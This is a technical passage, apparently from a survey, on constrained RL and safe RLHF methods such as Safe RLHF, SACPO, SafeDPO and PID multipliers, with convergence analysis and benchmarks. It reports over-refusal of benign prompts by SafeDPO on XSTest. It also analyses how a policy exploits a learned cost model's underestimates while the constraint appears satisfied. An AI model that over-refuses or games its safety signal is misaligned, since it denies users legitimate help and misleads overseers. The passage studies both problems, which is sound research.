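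The safety labels set a zero point for the safety scores. Comparisons can't do this because they determine only differences between scores, so adding 1 to every score changes none of the predicted preferences. Such a shift doesn't matter for the reward, but it can change whether the average safety score meets a fixed limit. Dai and colleagues set the zero point by imagining a response on the border between safe and unsafe and giving it a cost of 0. In their cost model, the probability that annotators will label a response harmful is σ(C), where C is the response's cost.

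Dai and colleagues first require C ≤ 0 for every response, but this is difficult to guarantee with reinforcement learning. They instead constrain the average over prompts and responses, E[C] + d ≤ 0, where d adjusts how strict the limit is. They then train the model with a primal-dual method.

*Safe RLHF* started from Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, and used three rounds of data collection and training. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the model to find prompts that still produced harmful responses. Human evaluators rated the final model significantly more helpful and more harmless than the original. However, *Safe RLHF* does not prove that training converges, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that the method gives no formal guarantee on how likely the trained model is to meet its constraint.

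### What the average hides

A model can have an average cost of zero and still give many harmful responses. If its responses had a cost of 4 on half of all prompts and −4 on the other half, it would satisfy the constraint with d = 0, but annotators would label about half of its responses harmful, since σ(4) is 0.98. A larger d makes the limit stricter, but very safe refusals on some prompts can still offset dangerous answers on others.

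The optimal policy also spreads the risk unevenly across prompts. Suppose two prompts are equally common, and each has a risky and a safe answer as before. The risky answer has no advantage in reward on prompt A and an advantage of 2 on prompt B. If the safe answer must have an average probability of 0.6, the same multiplier of about 1.51 applies to both prompts, and the policy gives the safe answer with probability 0.82 on A and only 0.38 on B. Most of the risk falls on the prompt where the risky answer earns the most. This maximises reward under a constraint on the average, but it may be the wrong way to handle dangerous requests.

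The average also depends on which prompts people send. If 90% of prompts in use were of type B, the same model would give the safe answer only 42% of the time. All CMDPs depend on the starting distribution in this way. Requiring 0.6 on each prompt separately would fix this, but it would take different multipliers, 0.405 for A and 2.405 for B.

### Training in successive steps

The method of Wachi and colleagues, Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Policy Optimization (SACPO), puts the factored optimum into practice without training a reward or cost model. It uses existing methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO inverts the formula for the optimal policy to get

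r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x).

The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when the two are compared. Training can therefore fit the policy directly to the annotators' choices. SACPO runs DPO on the helpfulness data, then again on the safety data with π_r as the reference and β/λ as the penalty. Either stage can instead use Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which needs only a label of "desirable" or "undesirable" for each response.

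Wachi and colleagues bound the lost value and the constraint violation, assuming the true scores are linear functions of known features. Both bounds contain the factor exp(2Γ/β), where Γ combines the errors in the estimated reward, the estimated safety score and the multiplier. Their main experiments use β = 0.1, which makes this factor about 7 when Γ = 0.1 and about 22,000 when Γ = 0.5. The bound on the violation also assumes that the trained policy satisfies the constraint under the estimated safety scores.

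Even when every estimate is exact, the bound on lost value stays above zero, at λ*(B − g_min), where B is an upper limit on the size of the scores. In the two-answer example with B = 1, the bound is 1.405 · 0.4 = 0.56, although the policy is optimal and so loses no value. The bound on the violation does fall to zero when the estimates are exact.

SACPO doesn't calculate λ, because Wachi and colleagues consider repeated updates too slow and unstable when measurements of a language model's performance are noisy. Instead, they try several values of β/λ or use P-SACPO, a variant that needs less computation. P-SACPO trains one model with a deliberately large multiplier λ̄ and averages its weights with those of the helpfulness-trained model, in proportions q and 1 − q. If the weights were the log-probabilities of the responses, the average would be exactly the optimal policy for the multiplier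 qλ̄. In the two-answer example, λ̄ = 2.81 and q = 0.5 would give the right answer. In a neural network, log-probabilities do not depend linearly on the weights, so P-SACPO has to be justified by experiment.

The experiments used the reproduced Alpaca-7B model and PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with more than 30,000 expert evaluations. GPT-4 judged helpfulness on 129 mostly benign prompts and safety on 83 prompts designed to provoke harmful responses. Training with DPO or KTO for helpfulness and then with DPO for safety outperformed Safe RLHF on both measures. Using KTO for the safety stage worked much worse, and Wachi and colleagues have no firm explanation.

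Reversing the order usually made little difference, as the theorem predicts, but at β/λ = 0.01 it produced a noticeable gap. The paper suggests that the model may be unable to represent the exact optimum, or that DPO may not reach it.

### Finding the multiplier before training

The multiplier can be calculated without training the language model at all. Averaging the formula for the maximum of the Lagrangian over prompts gives the dual function

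D(λ) = β E[ log Σ_y π_ref(y | x) exp( (r(x, y) + λg(x, y))/β ) ] − λ g_min.

The only policy in this formula is the reference policy, so a developer can draw responses from it once, score them, and reuse the scores for every λ. Huang, Li and colleagues use this in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) to reduce constrained training to a search over a few numbers followed by one ordinary training run. They call the version that uses reward and safety models MoCAN and the version that uses only preferences PeCAN.

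D is convex, and its slope is the average safety score of π_λ minus g_min. In the two-answer example, the slope is σ(λ − 1) − 0.6, which is zero at λ = 1.405. D's curvature there is 0.24, so gradient descent with a step size of 1 reduces a small error by about 24% per step. Huang and colleagues prove that gradient descent converges at a constant rate like this near the optimum if the scores are bounded, the Slater condition holds, and no combination of the safety scores depends only on the prompt.

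Huang and colleagues also avoid the zero-point problem. They require the average safety score to exceed the reference policy's by a chosen margin, so adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt doesn't change which policies meet the requirement.

They tested the calculation on 1,000 prompts, using 128 responses to each from the reproduced Alpaca-7B model. The multiplier converged at a constant rate for several margins, and they report that the dual calculation predicted the trained models' safety gains well. But if the reference model gives a certain kind of response once in 1,000 times, 128 samples will miss it on 88% of prompts. If training would make that response common, the calculation could badly misjudge the multiplier.

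The final training run must also come close to π_λ, which a neural network may not be able to represent. *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that one-shot methods are not optimal for this reason. Its method returns to dual descent, which trains the actual network at each value of the multiplier. The next section covers how limited policy classes affect such guarantees.

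### Forbidding every unsafe response

*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) returns to the constraint that Dai and colleagues relaxed, and gives every unsafe response a reward of minus infinity. The optimal policy is then proportional to π_ref exp(r/β) on safe responses and zero elsewhere. In the two-answer example, this policy always gives the safe answer, whatever the reward for the risky one.

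The safe set does not depend on the reward, so safety and preferences can be trained separately here. In principle, a developer could train for helpfulness alone and then discard unsafe responses, and the remaining responses would already have the right relative probabilities.

SafeDPO needs only helpfulness comparisons and a binary safety label for each response. If the preferred response is safe, SafeDPO leaves the pair unchanged. If only the other response is safe, it swaps the two, and if both are unsafe, it drops the pair. It then runs ordinary DPO on the edited data. An optional margin Δ strengthens the push towards the safe response in pairs where only one is safe, and Kim and colleagues prove that it doesn't change the optimum.

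The proof holds in a limit that training never reaches. In a mixed pair, the loss keeps falling as the unsafe response becomes less likely, so a trained model always gives that response some probability. Kim and colleagues also derive the result as the limit of finite penalties. If rewards span a range of 1, β = 0.1 and the reference policy gives safe responses at least 1% of the time, a penalty of about 2.2 keeps unsafe responses below 0.1%. Another weakness is that dropping a pair of unsafe responses removes the only direct evidence against either of them, so the model has to learn to avoid them by generalising from other prompts.

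The training set had about 27,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, and the test set had 3,000. The Alpaca-7B version gave safe responses to about 97% of test prompts according to a learned cost model, and to 100% according to GPT-4. The cost model's figure ranged from 95.5% to 97.9% across models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. Merely removing pairs whose preferred response was unsafe did not work nearly as well, so the swapped pairs seem to matter.

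Results on XSTest show the drawback of a hard constraint. The test set has 250 benign prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to kill someone in a video game, and 200 unsafe prompts. GPT-5.1 judged the responses.

| Training method | Benign prompts refused, fully or partly (of 250) | Harmful responses to unsafe prompts (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, helpfulness only | 0 | 171 |
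| DPO, unsafe preferences removed | 1 | 147 |
| DPO, harmlessness only | 10 | 37 |
| P-SACPO | 3 | 31 |
| SACPO | 6 | 28 |
| Safe RLHF | 8 | 31 |
| SafeDPO | 31 | 0 |

Compared with Safe RLHF, SafeDPO refused 23 more benign prompts and gave 31 fewer harmful responses. Kim and colleagues attribute the refusals to the hard constraint, which encourages caution on ambiguous prompts. Even a model with a perfect score on 200 prompts could have a true failure rate of up to about 1.5%.

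### Are the judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness independent?

Dai and colleagues told annotators to judge the two criteria independently, but the resulting scores may still be correlated. On dangerous prompts, the features that make an answer complete also tend to make it harmful, so the two rankings will often be opposed. The factored optimum still holds in this case because it applies to any pair of functions r and g. A more serious problem would arise if an annotator's opinion of one criterion affected the score for the other.

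There is good evidence of this in automated judges. In early tests, Wachi and colleagues found that GPT-4 rated safety-trained models as more helpful than people thought they were, and they therefore used separate prompts to measure helpfulness and safety. Kim and colleagues also suspect that GPT-4 favours safer responses when judging helpfulness, and their human evaluation supports this. Five annotators rated responses to 100 test questions:

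| Model | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 0.43 | 0.868 |
| Safe RLHF | 0.932 | 0.497 |
| SafeDPO | 0.943 | 0.499 |

The learned reward model and GPT-4 had not ranked the supervised model as the most helpful. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the dataset, which classifies helpfulness by other criteria than the ones they gave their own annotators. So the dataset's helpfulness labels may already include some judgement of safety, despite the instructions to keep the two apart.

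The effect on training depends on the direction of the leak. Suppose the helpfulness score is r + ag, which includes some credit for safety. The optimal policy doesn't change if a is at most λ*, because the multiplier falls by a to compensate. In the two-answer example with a = 0.5, λ falls from 1.405 to 0.905 and the safe answer keeps its probability of 0.6. With a = 2, the multiplier is zero and the probability rises to 0.73, so the policy is safe but earns less reward than it could. A developer who kept the multiplier fixed would also get a safer policy than intended.

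Helpfulness can also leak into the safety labels, which can defeat the constraint. If the safety score is really g + 0.5r, the risky answer scores 0.5 instead of 0. The policy trained only for reward gives the safe answer with probability 0.27, so its average safety score is 0.63. This already exceeds the threshold of 0.6, so the algorithm would do no safety training. For a constrained method, keeping helpfulness out of the safety labels is therefore more important than keeping safety out of the helpfulness labels.

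### Does training converge?

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) places these methods in a common framework. They all alternate between a policy step and a multiplier step, but differ in how thoroughly they solve for the policy. Safe RLHF takes a few gradient steps, Zhang and colleagues nearly solve for the best policy at each multiplier, and Huang and colleagues use the exact formula.

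Taking only a few steps can make the final policy oscillate, so Li and colleagues add the optimistic updates described earlier. They prove that if the algorithm can choose any probability distribution over responses, the KL divergence from the optimal policy plus the squared error in the multipliers shrinks by at least a constant factor per round. The proof assumes the Slater condition, bounded scores and a reference policy that gives every response a probability of at least p_min > 0.

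For a neural network, convergence is proved only to a neighbourhood of the optimum. The size of this neighbourhood depends on the errors in each update and on p_min. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and responses of 100 tokens, p_min cannot exceed about 10⁻⁴⁵⁰, so it is unclear whether the bound is informative for real models.

Their small test has two answers, with rewards 1 and 0, and allows the first with probability at most 0.3. The reference policy also gives the first answer probability 0.3, so it is already optimal. With β at 0.05 and step sizes of 0.6, the optimistic method converged and the ordinary one did not.

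This failure depends on the step size. The KL penalty acts as friction, as the entropy bonus did earlier. If both variables update at the same time with the same step size α, each round multiplies the squared size of a small error by about 1 − αβ + 0.21α². The ordinary method therefore converges when started near the solution if α is below 0.05/0.21, or about 0.24. Optimism allows larger steps here but isn't required for convergence.

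The same caution applies to Li and colleagues' test on Alpaca-7B with PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, where they chose large step sizes to make the ordinary method unstable. The optimistic method reached higher reward and safety scores. This is evidence that it tolerates poor settings, but not that it beats a well-tuned ordinary method. The tested version also differed from the analysed one by applying the prediction only to the multiplier. Learned models supplied the scores in both training and evaluation.

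All these results treat a response as one decision. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) instead models a continuing conversation as a discounted CMDP. It gives two primal-dual algorithms that work without fitting a reward model, and proves that they converge globally at polynomial rates in the number of gradient steps, the length of the sampled conversations and the number of questions asked of annotators.

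Training in two stages remains valid in this setting if the KL penalty is discounted like the reward. After an exact first stage,

β log( π_r(a | s)/π_ref(a | s) ) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] − V(s),

where V(s) is the highest reward value from s after subtracting the KL penalty. Over a whole conversation, the V terms cancel except for the first. Staying close to π_r in the second stage is therefore equivalent to earning the original reward while staying close to π_ref.

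Methods that learn from live feedback may also cause harm during training. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some of these methods estimate gradients by running slightly altered policies, which might violate the constraints even if the main policy doesn't. It combines this kind of estimate with an interior-point method, which keeps policies strictly inside the limits, and proves that, with high probability, every policy run in training meets all the harmlessness constraints. The constraints apply to averages, so single responses can still be harmful.

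### Preferences in control tasks

Robots and vehicles make many decisions in a row, so errors in learned rewards and costs can compound. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, therefore train a policy directly on recorded behaviour. Their method, PreSa, uses comparisons between short trajectory segments as feedback on reward, and a binary label on each segment as feedback on safety. It minimises the error in predicting the comparisons while requiring the policy to classify segments correctly with an average probability of at least δ. The policy classifies a segment as safe if it makes that segment more likely than a reference policy does.

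This constraint has a multiplier, but it does not limit the policy's expected cost. With δ = 0.9, for example, the policy could meet the constraint while misclassifying the most dangerous tenth of the segments. Gong and colleagues still report that, on simulated control tasks with synthetic feedback, PreSa produced safe policies with higher rewards than other methods that learn from such feedback, and matched or exceeded the safety of methods that had access to the true costs. With real human feedback on driving, it completed more of the task and behaved safely more often than an adapted version of Safe RLHF.

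*PREFINE* (Verma, Kulur and colleagues, 2026) starts with a policy that already earns a high reward and adjusts it for safety, much like the second stage of SACPO. It uses 100 safe and 20 unsafe trajectories per task. At each recorded state, the current policy proposes an alternative action. A DPO-style loss then favours the recorded action if the trajectory is safe and the alternative if the trajectory is unsafe. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that individual comparisons can be wrong, because a safe trajectory may contain unsafe actions. A second loss term trains the policy to imitate the safe, high-reward trajectories. Without this term, the reward fell sharply within 10,000 training steps.

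PREFINE reduced the average normalised cost across 12 simulated tasks from 5.65 to 0.36, where values up to 1 count as safe. It met the limit in 11 tasks and exceeded it in one, a car driving in a circle, where the cost was 1.23. The average normalised reward fell from 0.87 to 0.65, although Verma and colleagues describe the original performance as retained. The reward stayed at 0.93 for a simulated ant and dropped from 0.95 to 0.41 for a rolling ball.

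PREFINE has no multiplier for the cost limit. The limit affects training only by determining which trajectories count as safe. The loss does not ensure that the final policy's expected cost is within the limit, so an operator has to measure that cost separately.

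## Do the guarantees carry over to neural networks?

The guarantees only partly carry over to neural networks. The duality gap stays small if a network can represent nearly every policy, but no current convergence theorem covers the networks that developers normally train. In benchmarks, methods that adjust the multiplier usually bring a network's cost within the budget, but its reward can be far lower than with other settings of the same method.

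A policy network takes the state as input and outputs action probabilities, or the mean and spread of a continuous action. Its weights θ determine a policy π_θ. The proof of zero duality gap uses a weighted average of two policies' occupancy measures. There may be no choice of weights that produces a policy with this averaged measure, so the proof doesn't apply directly.

### How policy errors accumulate

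Paternain and colleagues call a class of policies ε-universal if, for every policy π, some θ satisfies

Σ_a |π_θ(a | s) − π(a | s)| ≤ ε in every state s.

This distance is 0 for identical policies and 2 for policies that never choose the same action. The distance between the two occupancy measures, summed over all state-action pairs, is then at most ε/(1 − γ).

To see why, let e_t be the distance between the two distributions over states and actions at step t. Both policies start from the same distribution, so e₀ is at most ε. The transition rule is also the same for both, so their state distributions at step t differ by at most e_{t−1}, and the choice of action adds at most ε. It follows that e_t ≤ (t + 1)ε, and the discounted average is

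(1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t (t + 1) ε = ε/(1 − γ).

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is too loose to guarantee much about the network. It equals 1, which is half the largest possible distance. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the reward values could differ by 50, when the highest possible value is 100.

A small error in the policy can cause a large loss in value, so this is not just a weakness of the proof. Suppose a robot walks along a narrow ledge and earns 1 per step until it falls. A perfect policy has a value of 100. A policy that makes a wrong step with probability 0.005, a distance of 0.01 from the perfect policy, has a value of only 67. If the robot could recover immediately and lost only that step's reward, its value would be 99.5.

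### The duality gap for a restricted class

Suppose replacing a policy with the closest network changes its reward and cost values by at most Δ. For rewards and costs between 0 and 1, the argument above gives Δ = ε/(2(1 − γ)²).

The network closest to the optimal policy for the tighter budget b − Δ has a cost of at most b and a reward of at least F(b − Δ) − Δ, where F is the best reward as a function of the budget. Since F is concave, F(b − Δ) is at least F(b) − λ_Δ Δ, where λ_Δ is the optimal multiplier for the tighter budget.

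Let P_θ be the best reward that any network achieves within the budget b, and D_θ the lowest value of the dual when only networks are allowed. The dual is always an upper bound, so P_θ ≤ D_θ. Restricting the policies can't raise the dual function, so D_θ ≤ V_r(π*). Together,

V_r(π*) − (1 + λ_Δ)Δ ≤ P_θ ≤ D_θ ≤ V_r(π*).

The duality gap D_θ − P_θ is therefore at most (1 + λ_Δ)Δ. Paternain and colleagues prove a bound of the same form on D_θ by comparing dual functions. The term ε/(1 − γ) in their formula is correct for values measured as shares of discounted time, but for discounted totals it needs another factor of 1/(1 − γ), which one step of their proof omits.

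With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.00001, Δ is 0.05, and the gap is at most 0.55 if the multiplier λ_Δ is 10. With ε = 0.01, Δ is 50. If costs are nonnegative and the budget is below 50, no policy can then meet the tighter budget, so the bound guarantees nothing. Strict safety limits need an especially accurate network because they leave little room to tighten the budget and can make λ_Δ large.

Paternain and colleagues tested how the policy's expressiveness affects the duality gap, using a grid world with two bridges where the agent had to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. They made the policy less expressive by grouping cells, so the agent had to behave the same way throughout each group. The duality gap grew as the groups became coarser, and with the coarsest grouping the agent could not learn a successful policy.

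### Can a network represent nearly every policy?

With continuous states, no ordinary network meets the definition for a small ε. Suppose a policy moves slowly within one metre of a pedestrian and fast beyond that. Because a network's output changes continuously with distance, a network that moves fast with probability p at exactly one metre differs from this policy by about 2p just inside the boundary and 2(1 − p) just outside it. One of these is at least 1, however large the network is.

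This problem is fixable because the proof uses only the average error over the states that π visits, and a large network can make that average small by switching sharply near the boundary.

Paternain and colleagues also acknowledge that most policy networks for continuous actions are limited to outputting the mean of a distribution, and sometimes its variance. A car might need to overtake in 40% of cases and stay behind in the rest, but a policy with a single bell curve would often choose something in between. This matters more under a constraint, since the optimal policy may have to mix two very different actions.

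### What the convergence theorems assume

A small duality gap does not mean that training will find the best network. The strongest theorems on the final policy use log-linear policies,

π_θ(a | s) ∝ exp( θ · φ(s, a) ),

where φ(s, a) is a fixed list of features. This describes a network whose last layer is trained while all earlier layers stay frozen. Developers usually train every layer, so the features change and the theorems no longer apply.

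Other theorems use compatible function approximation, which estimates each action's advantage as a linear function of the gradient of log π_θ(a | s). This gradient measures how each weight affects the action's probability, and any differentiable network has one. But the estimate must be accurate in the states that the optimal policy visits, and the data come from the current policy, which may rarely reach those states.

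Some of these theorems also require a non-degenerate Fisher matrix, meaning that every small change in the weights changes the policy by at least a fixed proportion. For the delivery robot with p = 1/(1 + e^{−θ}), the matrix is the single number p(1 − p). It falls from 0.24 at p = 0.4 to about 0.001 at p = 0.999 and approaches 0 as p approaches 1, so it has no positive lower bound. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* notes that log-linear policies fail this condition.

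Standard deep networks also fail this condition. In a network with rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it does not change the policy, so some changes in the weights have no effect. A simpler policy, such as a normal distribution with a fixed spread and a mean that is linear in fixed features, can meet the condition if the agent visits sufficiently varied states.

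*Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* compares five results for restricted policies, including its own new result and one by Mondal and Aggarwal (2026). The third column gives the largest error the features may leave, ignoring constants.

| Method | Policy updates | Allowed error | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmented Lagrangian, May 2026 | 1/ε⁶ | ε¹⁶ | Log-linear policy, coverage |
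| Ding and colleagues, regularised | 1/ε⁶ | ε⁸ | Log-linear policy, compatible approximation |
| Montenegro and colleagues | 1/ε⁶ | Depends on the Fisher matrix | Coverage, compatible approximation, non-degenerate Fisher matrix |
| Mondal and Aggarwal | 1/ε⁴ | ε⁶ | Compatible approximation, non-degenerate Fisher matrix |
| Single loop, October 2026 | 1/ε^{3.5} | ε⁴ | Log-linear policy |

The ε⁴ in the last row arises because the algorithm magnifies an error in the action values in three steps. The policy depends on the action values divided by the entropy weight τ, so an error of e changes the log-probabilities, and therefore the measured cost, by order e/τ. The quadratic term on the multiplier has weight μ, so the change in cost shifts the multiplier by order e/(τμ). The policy's sensitivity to the multiplier adds another factor of 1/τ. With τ and μ both of order ε, the final error is of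 order e/ε³, which stays below ε only if e is of order ε⁴ or smaller.

For ε = 0.01, the error must be no more than about 10⁻⁸. Rounding a number near 1 in single-precision arithmetic, which is common in deep learning, can alone cause an error of 6 × 10⁻⁸. For ε = 0.1, the limit is 10⁻⁴, which is less strict but still has to hold at every state-action pair.

The October method fits action values on a fixed set of state-action pairs, so it doesn't rely on the current policy's data. With d features, at most d(d + 1)/2 pairs are enough to keep the error elsewhere within about √d times the features' own approximation error, plus a term for imperfect fitting. The set depends only on the features, so the algorithm can reuse it at every multiplier. The agent probably needs a simulator that can start from those pairs. The paper leaves general function approximation, which would include networks that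 learn their own features, to future work.

Tran and colleagues require less of the policy features, which only have to represent differences between actions in the same state. Near a cliff, for example, every action may have a low value, but the policy only has to pick the best one. Their proof also requires optimistic value estimates, which must be at least as high as their own Bellman update at every state-action pair. They construct such estimates for linear CMDPs, but training an ordinary value network to minimise average error does not ensure this.

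### When the cost signal is wrong

All these theorems assume that the cost function measures the harm that the designer wants to limit. Suppose the agent instead learns from a cost model ĉ that differs from the true cost c by at most δ in every state and action. For any policy, the two cost values differ by at most δ/(1 − γ), so keeping the estimated cost within the budget guarantees only

V_c(π) ≤ b + δ/(1 − γ).

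With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the true cost can exceed the budget by 1. Tightening the budget by 1 restores the guarantee if some policy can meet the tighter limit. A hard constraint has no comparable tolerance for error, because a safety filter can let the agent fail if it marks as safe even one state from which failure is unavoidable.

A developer usually knows only the average error on a test set. This is a much weaker guarantee, because the trained policy may visit different states. If it visits some states 100 times as often as they appear in the test data, an average error of 0.001 could become 0.1.

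Training makes such a shift likely. The penalised reward is

r − λĉ = (r − λc) + λ(c − ĉ),

so the agent receives a bonus wherever the model underestimates the cost, and a higher multiplier makes the bonus larger.

For example, suppose the delivery robot can choose among 100 fast routes, all with a reward of 1 and a true cost of 1. The model's cost estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. The robot prefers the route with the lowest estimate, which averages about 0.75. With a budget of 0.4, it takes that route with probability 0.4/0.75, or about 0.53, so its expected true cost is about 0.53. With 10,000 routes, the lowest estimate falls to about 0.61 and the expected true cost rises to about 0.65. The model would look unbiased in a test on random routes, but the robot chooses the route whose cost the model underestimates most.

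Adjusting the multiplier does not help, because the estimated cost is exactly 0.4, so the algorithm detects no violation. An error in predicting future costs is less serious if the agent can still measure the true cost of each run, since the multiplier rises when those measurements exceed the budget. An error in the cost signal itself requires independent checks on the trained policy's behaviour. Collecting new labels after each round of training, as Dai and colleagues did for Safe RLHF, provides some of these checks.

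### Controlling the multiplier

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, treat the multiplier as a problem in control engineering. The ordinary update adds up past violations, which engineers call integral control. Stooke and colleagues add a proportional term, which responds to the current violation, and a derivative term, which responds to its rate of change. If e_k = V_c(π_k) − b, the basic form is

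λ_k = max{ 0, K_P e_k + K_I (e₁ + … + e_k) + K_D (e_k − e_{k−1}) },

where the three constants K_P, K_I and K_D are called gains.

In the robot example, the proportional term starts to fall as soon as p does, which counteracts the overshoot. If the accumulated sum replaces λ in D, the distance used earlier to analyse the oscillation, then the proportional term changes D by −K_P(p − 0.4)² per round, to first order. The loop therefore turns inwards if the steps are small enough. The term vanishes when p = 0.4, so unlike regularising the multiplier, it does not shift the solution. It has the same effect as the squared penalty in the augmented Lagrangian. The derivative term can react before the cost reaches the budget, but it also amplifies noise in the measured cost.

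The evidence for neural networks is experimental. Stooke and colleagues reported state-of-the-art results on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, and less sensitivity to settings. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues, 2024) also found that a related controller stabilised the multiplier and that its settings had predictable effects.

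Papers that propose competing methods report less favourable results:

- *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID and ordinary multiplier updates, even after considerable tuning. On a task with a simulated car, both had an average reward of 2.91. PID had the lower mean cost, 13.7 against 16.7, but its 99th percentile was higher, at 83 against 64.
- *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) varied the derivative gain. On one task, the average cost was 35 with a gain of 1 and 121 with a gain of 0.001. The gain with the lowest average cost was 0.01 on that task and 0.1 on another.
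- *LOCU* (2026) tested PID with several constraints at once and found that the cost followed its limit fairly steadily only within a narrow range of gains.
- *SHAPO* (2026) reports that the initial multiplier also affects the balance between reward and cost.

These papers all come from researchers with a stake in the conclusion, whether for or against PID, so a comparison by people who were not proposing a new algorithm is more informative.

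### An independent benchmark

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods on eight simulated robot tasks, each with three difficulty levels. The tasks included reaching goals among hazards and walking under a low ceiling. Each method trained for 500 million steps with ten random seeds. A method counted as safe on a task if its final policy had an average undiscounted cost below 25 per episode.

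Most of the methods build on proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that clips its updates to keep them small. The table shows numbers of tasks, converted from the published percentages. The last column shows the number of tasks on which a method had the highest reward of any safe method.

| Method | Safe at level 1 (of 8) | Safe at level 2 (of 8) | Safe at level 3 (of 8) | Best safe reward (of 24) |
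|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, cost ignored | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Fixed penalty | 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Gradient-updated multiplier | 7 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| PID multiplier | 8 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Sauté, remaining budget in the state | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| P3O, penalty that grows after violations | 5 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| FOCOPS, trust region | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| CRPO, alternating reward and cost steps | 6 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

The fixed penalty worked on most of the easy tasks but few of the hard ones, as one would expect if harder tasks need a larger multiplier. Adjusting the multiplier by gradient steps was the safest method. It met the limit on 23 of 24 tasks, compared with 19 for PID, but it rarely earned the highest reward.

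Sauté's exact optimum keeps every run within the budget, but the trained networks kept even the average over runs within the limit on only 6 of 24 tasks.

During training at level 1, PID exceeded the limit by less than the gradient-updated multiplier did on every task where either exceeded it, which supports the claim that PID reduces overshoot. P3O usually learned faster than both, but its average excess on one task was larger than the budget.

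Tomilin and colleagues also varied each method's settings. The final cost stayed close to the limit across most settings of both multiplier methods, so the extreme sensitivity to settings reported in some of the competing papers may not be typical of problems with one constraint. Reward depended much more on the underlying learning algorithm's settings than on the multiplier's. On a task where a robot pushes a block, reducing PPO's clipping range from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the rewards of the two multiplier methods and P3O from between 25 and 34 to about 81. This put them ahead of FOCOPS, so the ranking in the table partly reflects the chosen settings.

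The starting policy also affected the results. On the hardest version of a walking task, methods trained from scratch were overly cautious and left much of the budget unused. They performed better when they started from a policy trained without the constraint, even with the same total number of training steps. A method that converged to the global optimum would perform equally well from either start, so the runs from scratch had either stopped at worse policies or not finished learning.

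Ten seeds are enough to support the broad pattern but not small differences. The 95% confidence interval extended about 5% on either side of the mean on the easiest tasks and 30% on the hardest. With three seeds, it extended 40% on average. On two tasks the first three runs happened to agree, which made the results look more certain than they were.

Tomilin and colleagues changed the cost limit for the gradient-updated multiplier to 15 or 35. Tightening the limit reduced the reward much more than loosening it by the same amount increased the reward. A concave F predicts this pattern for optimal policies, and it also appeared in these trained networks. Learning from camera images was harder. On five of the eight tasks, none of the four methods tested with images learned a useful policy, even at the easiest level and without a constraint.
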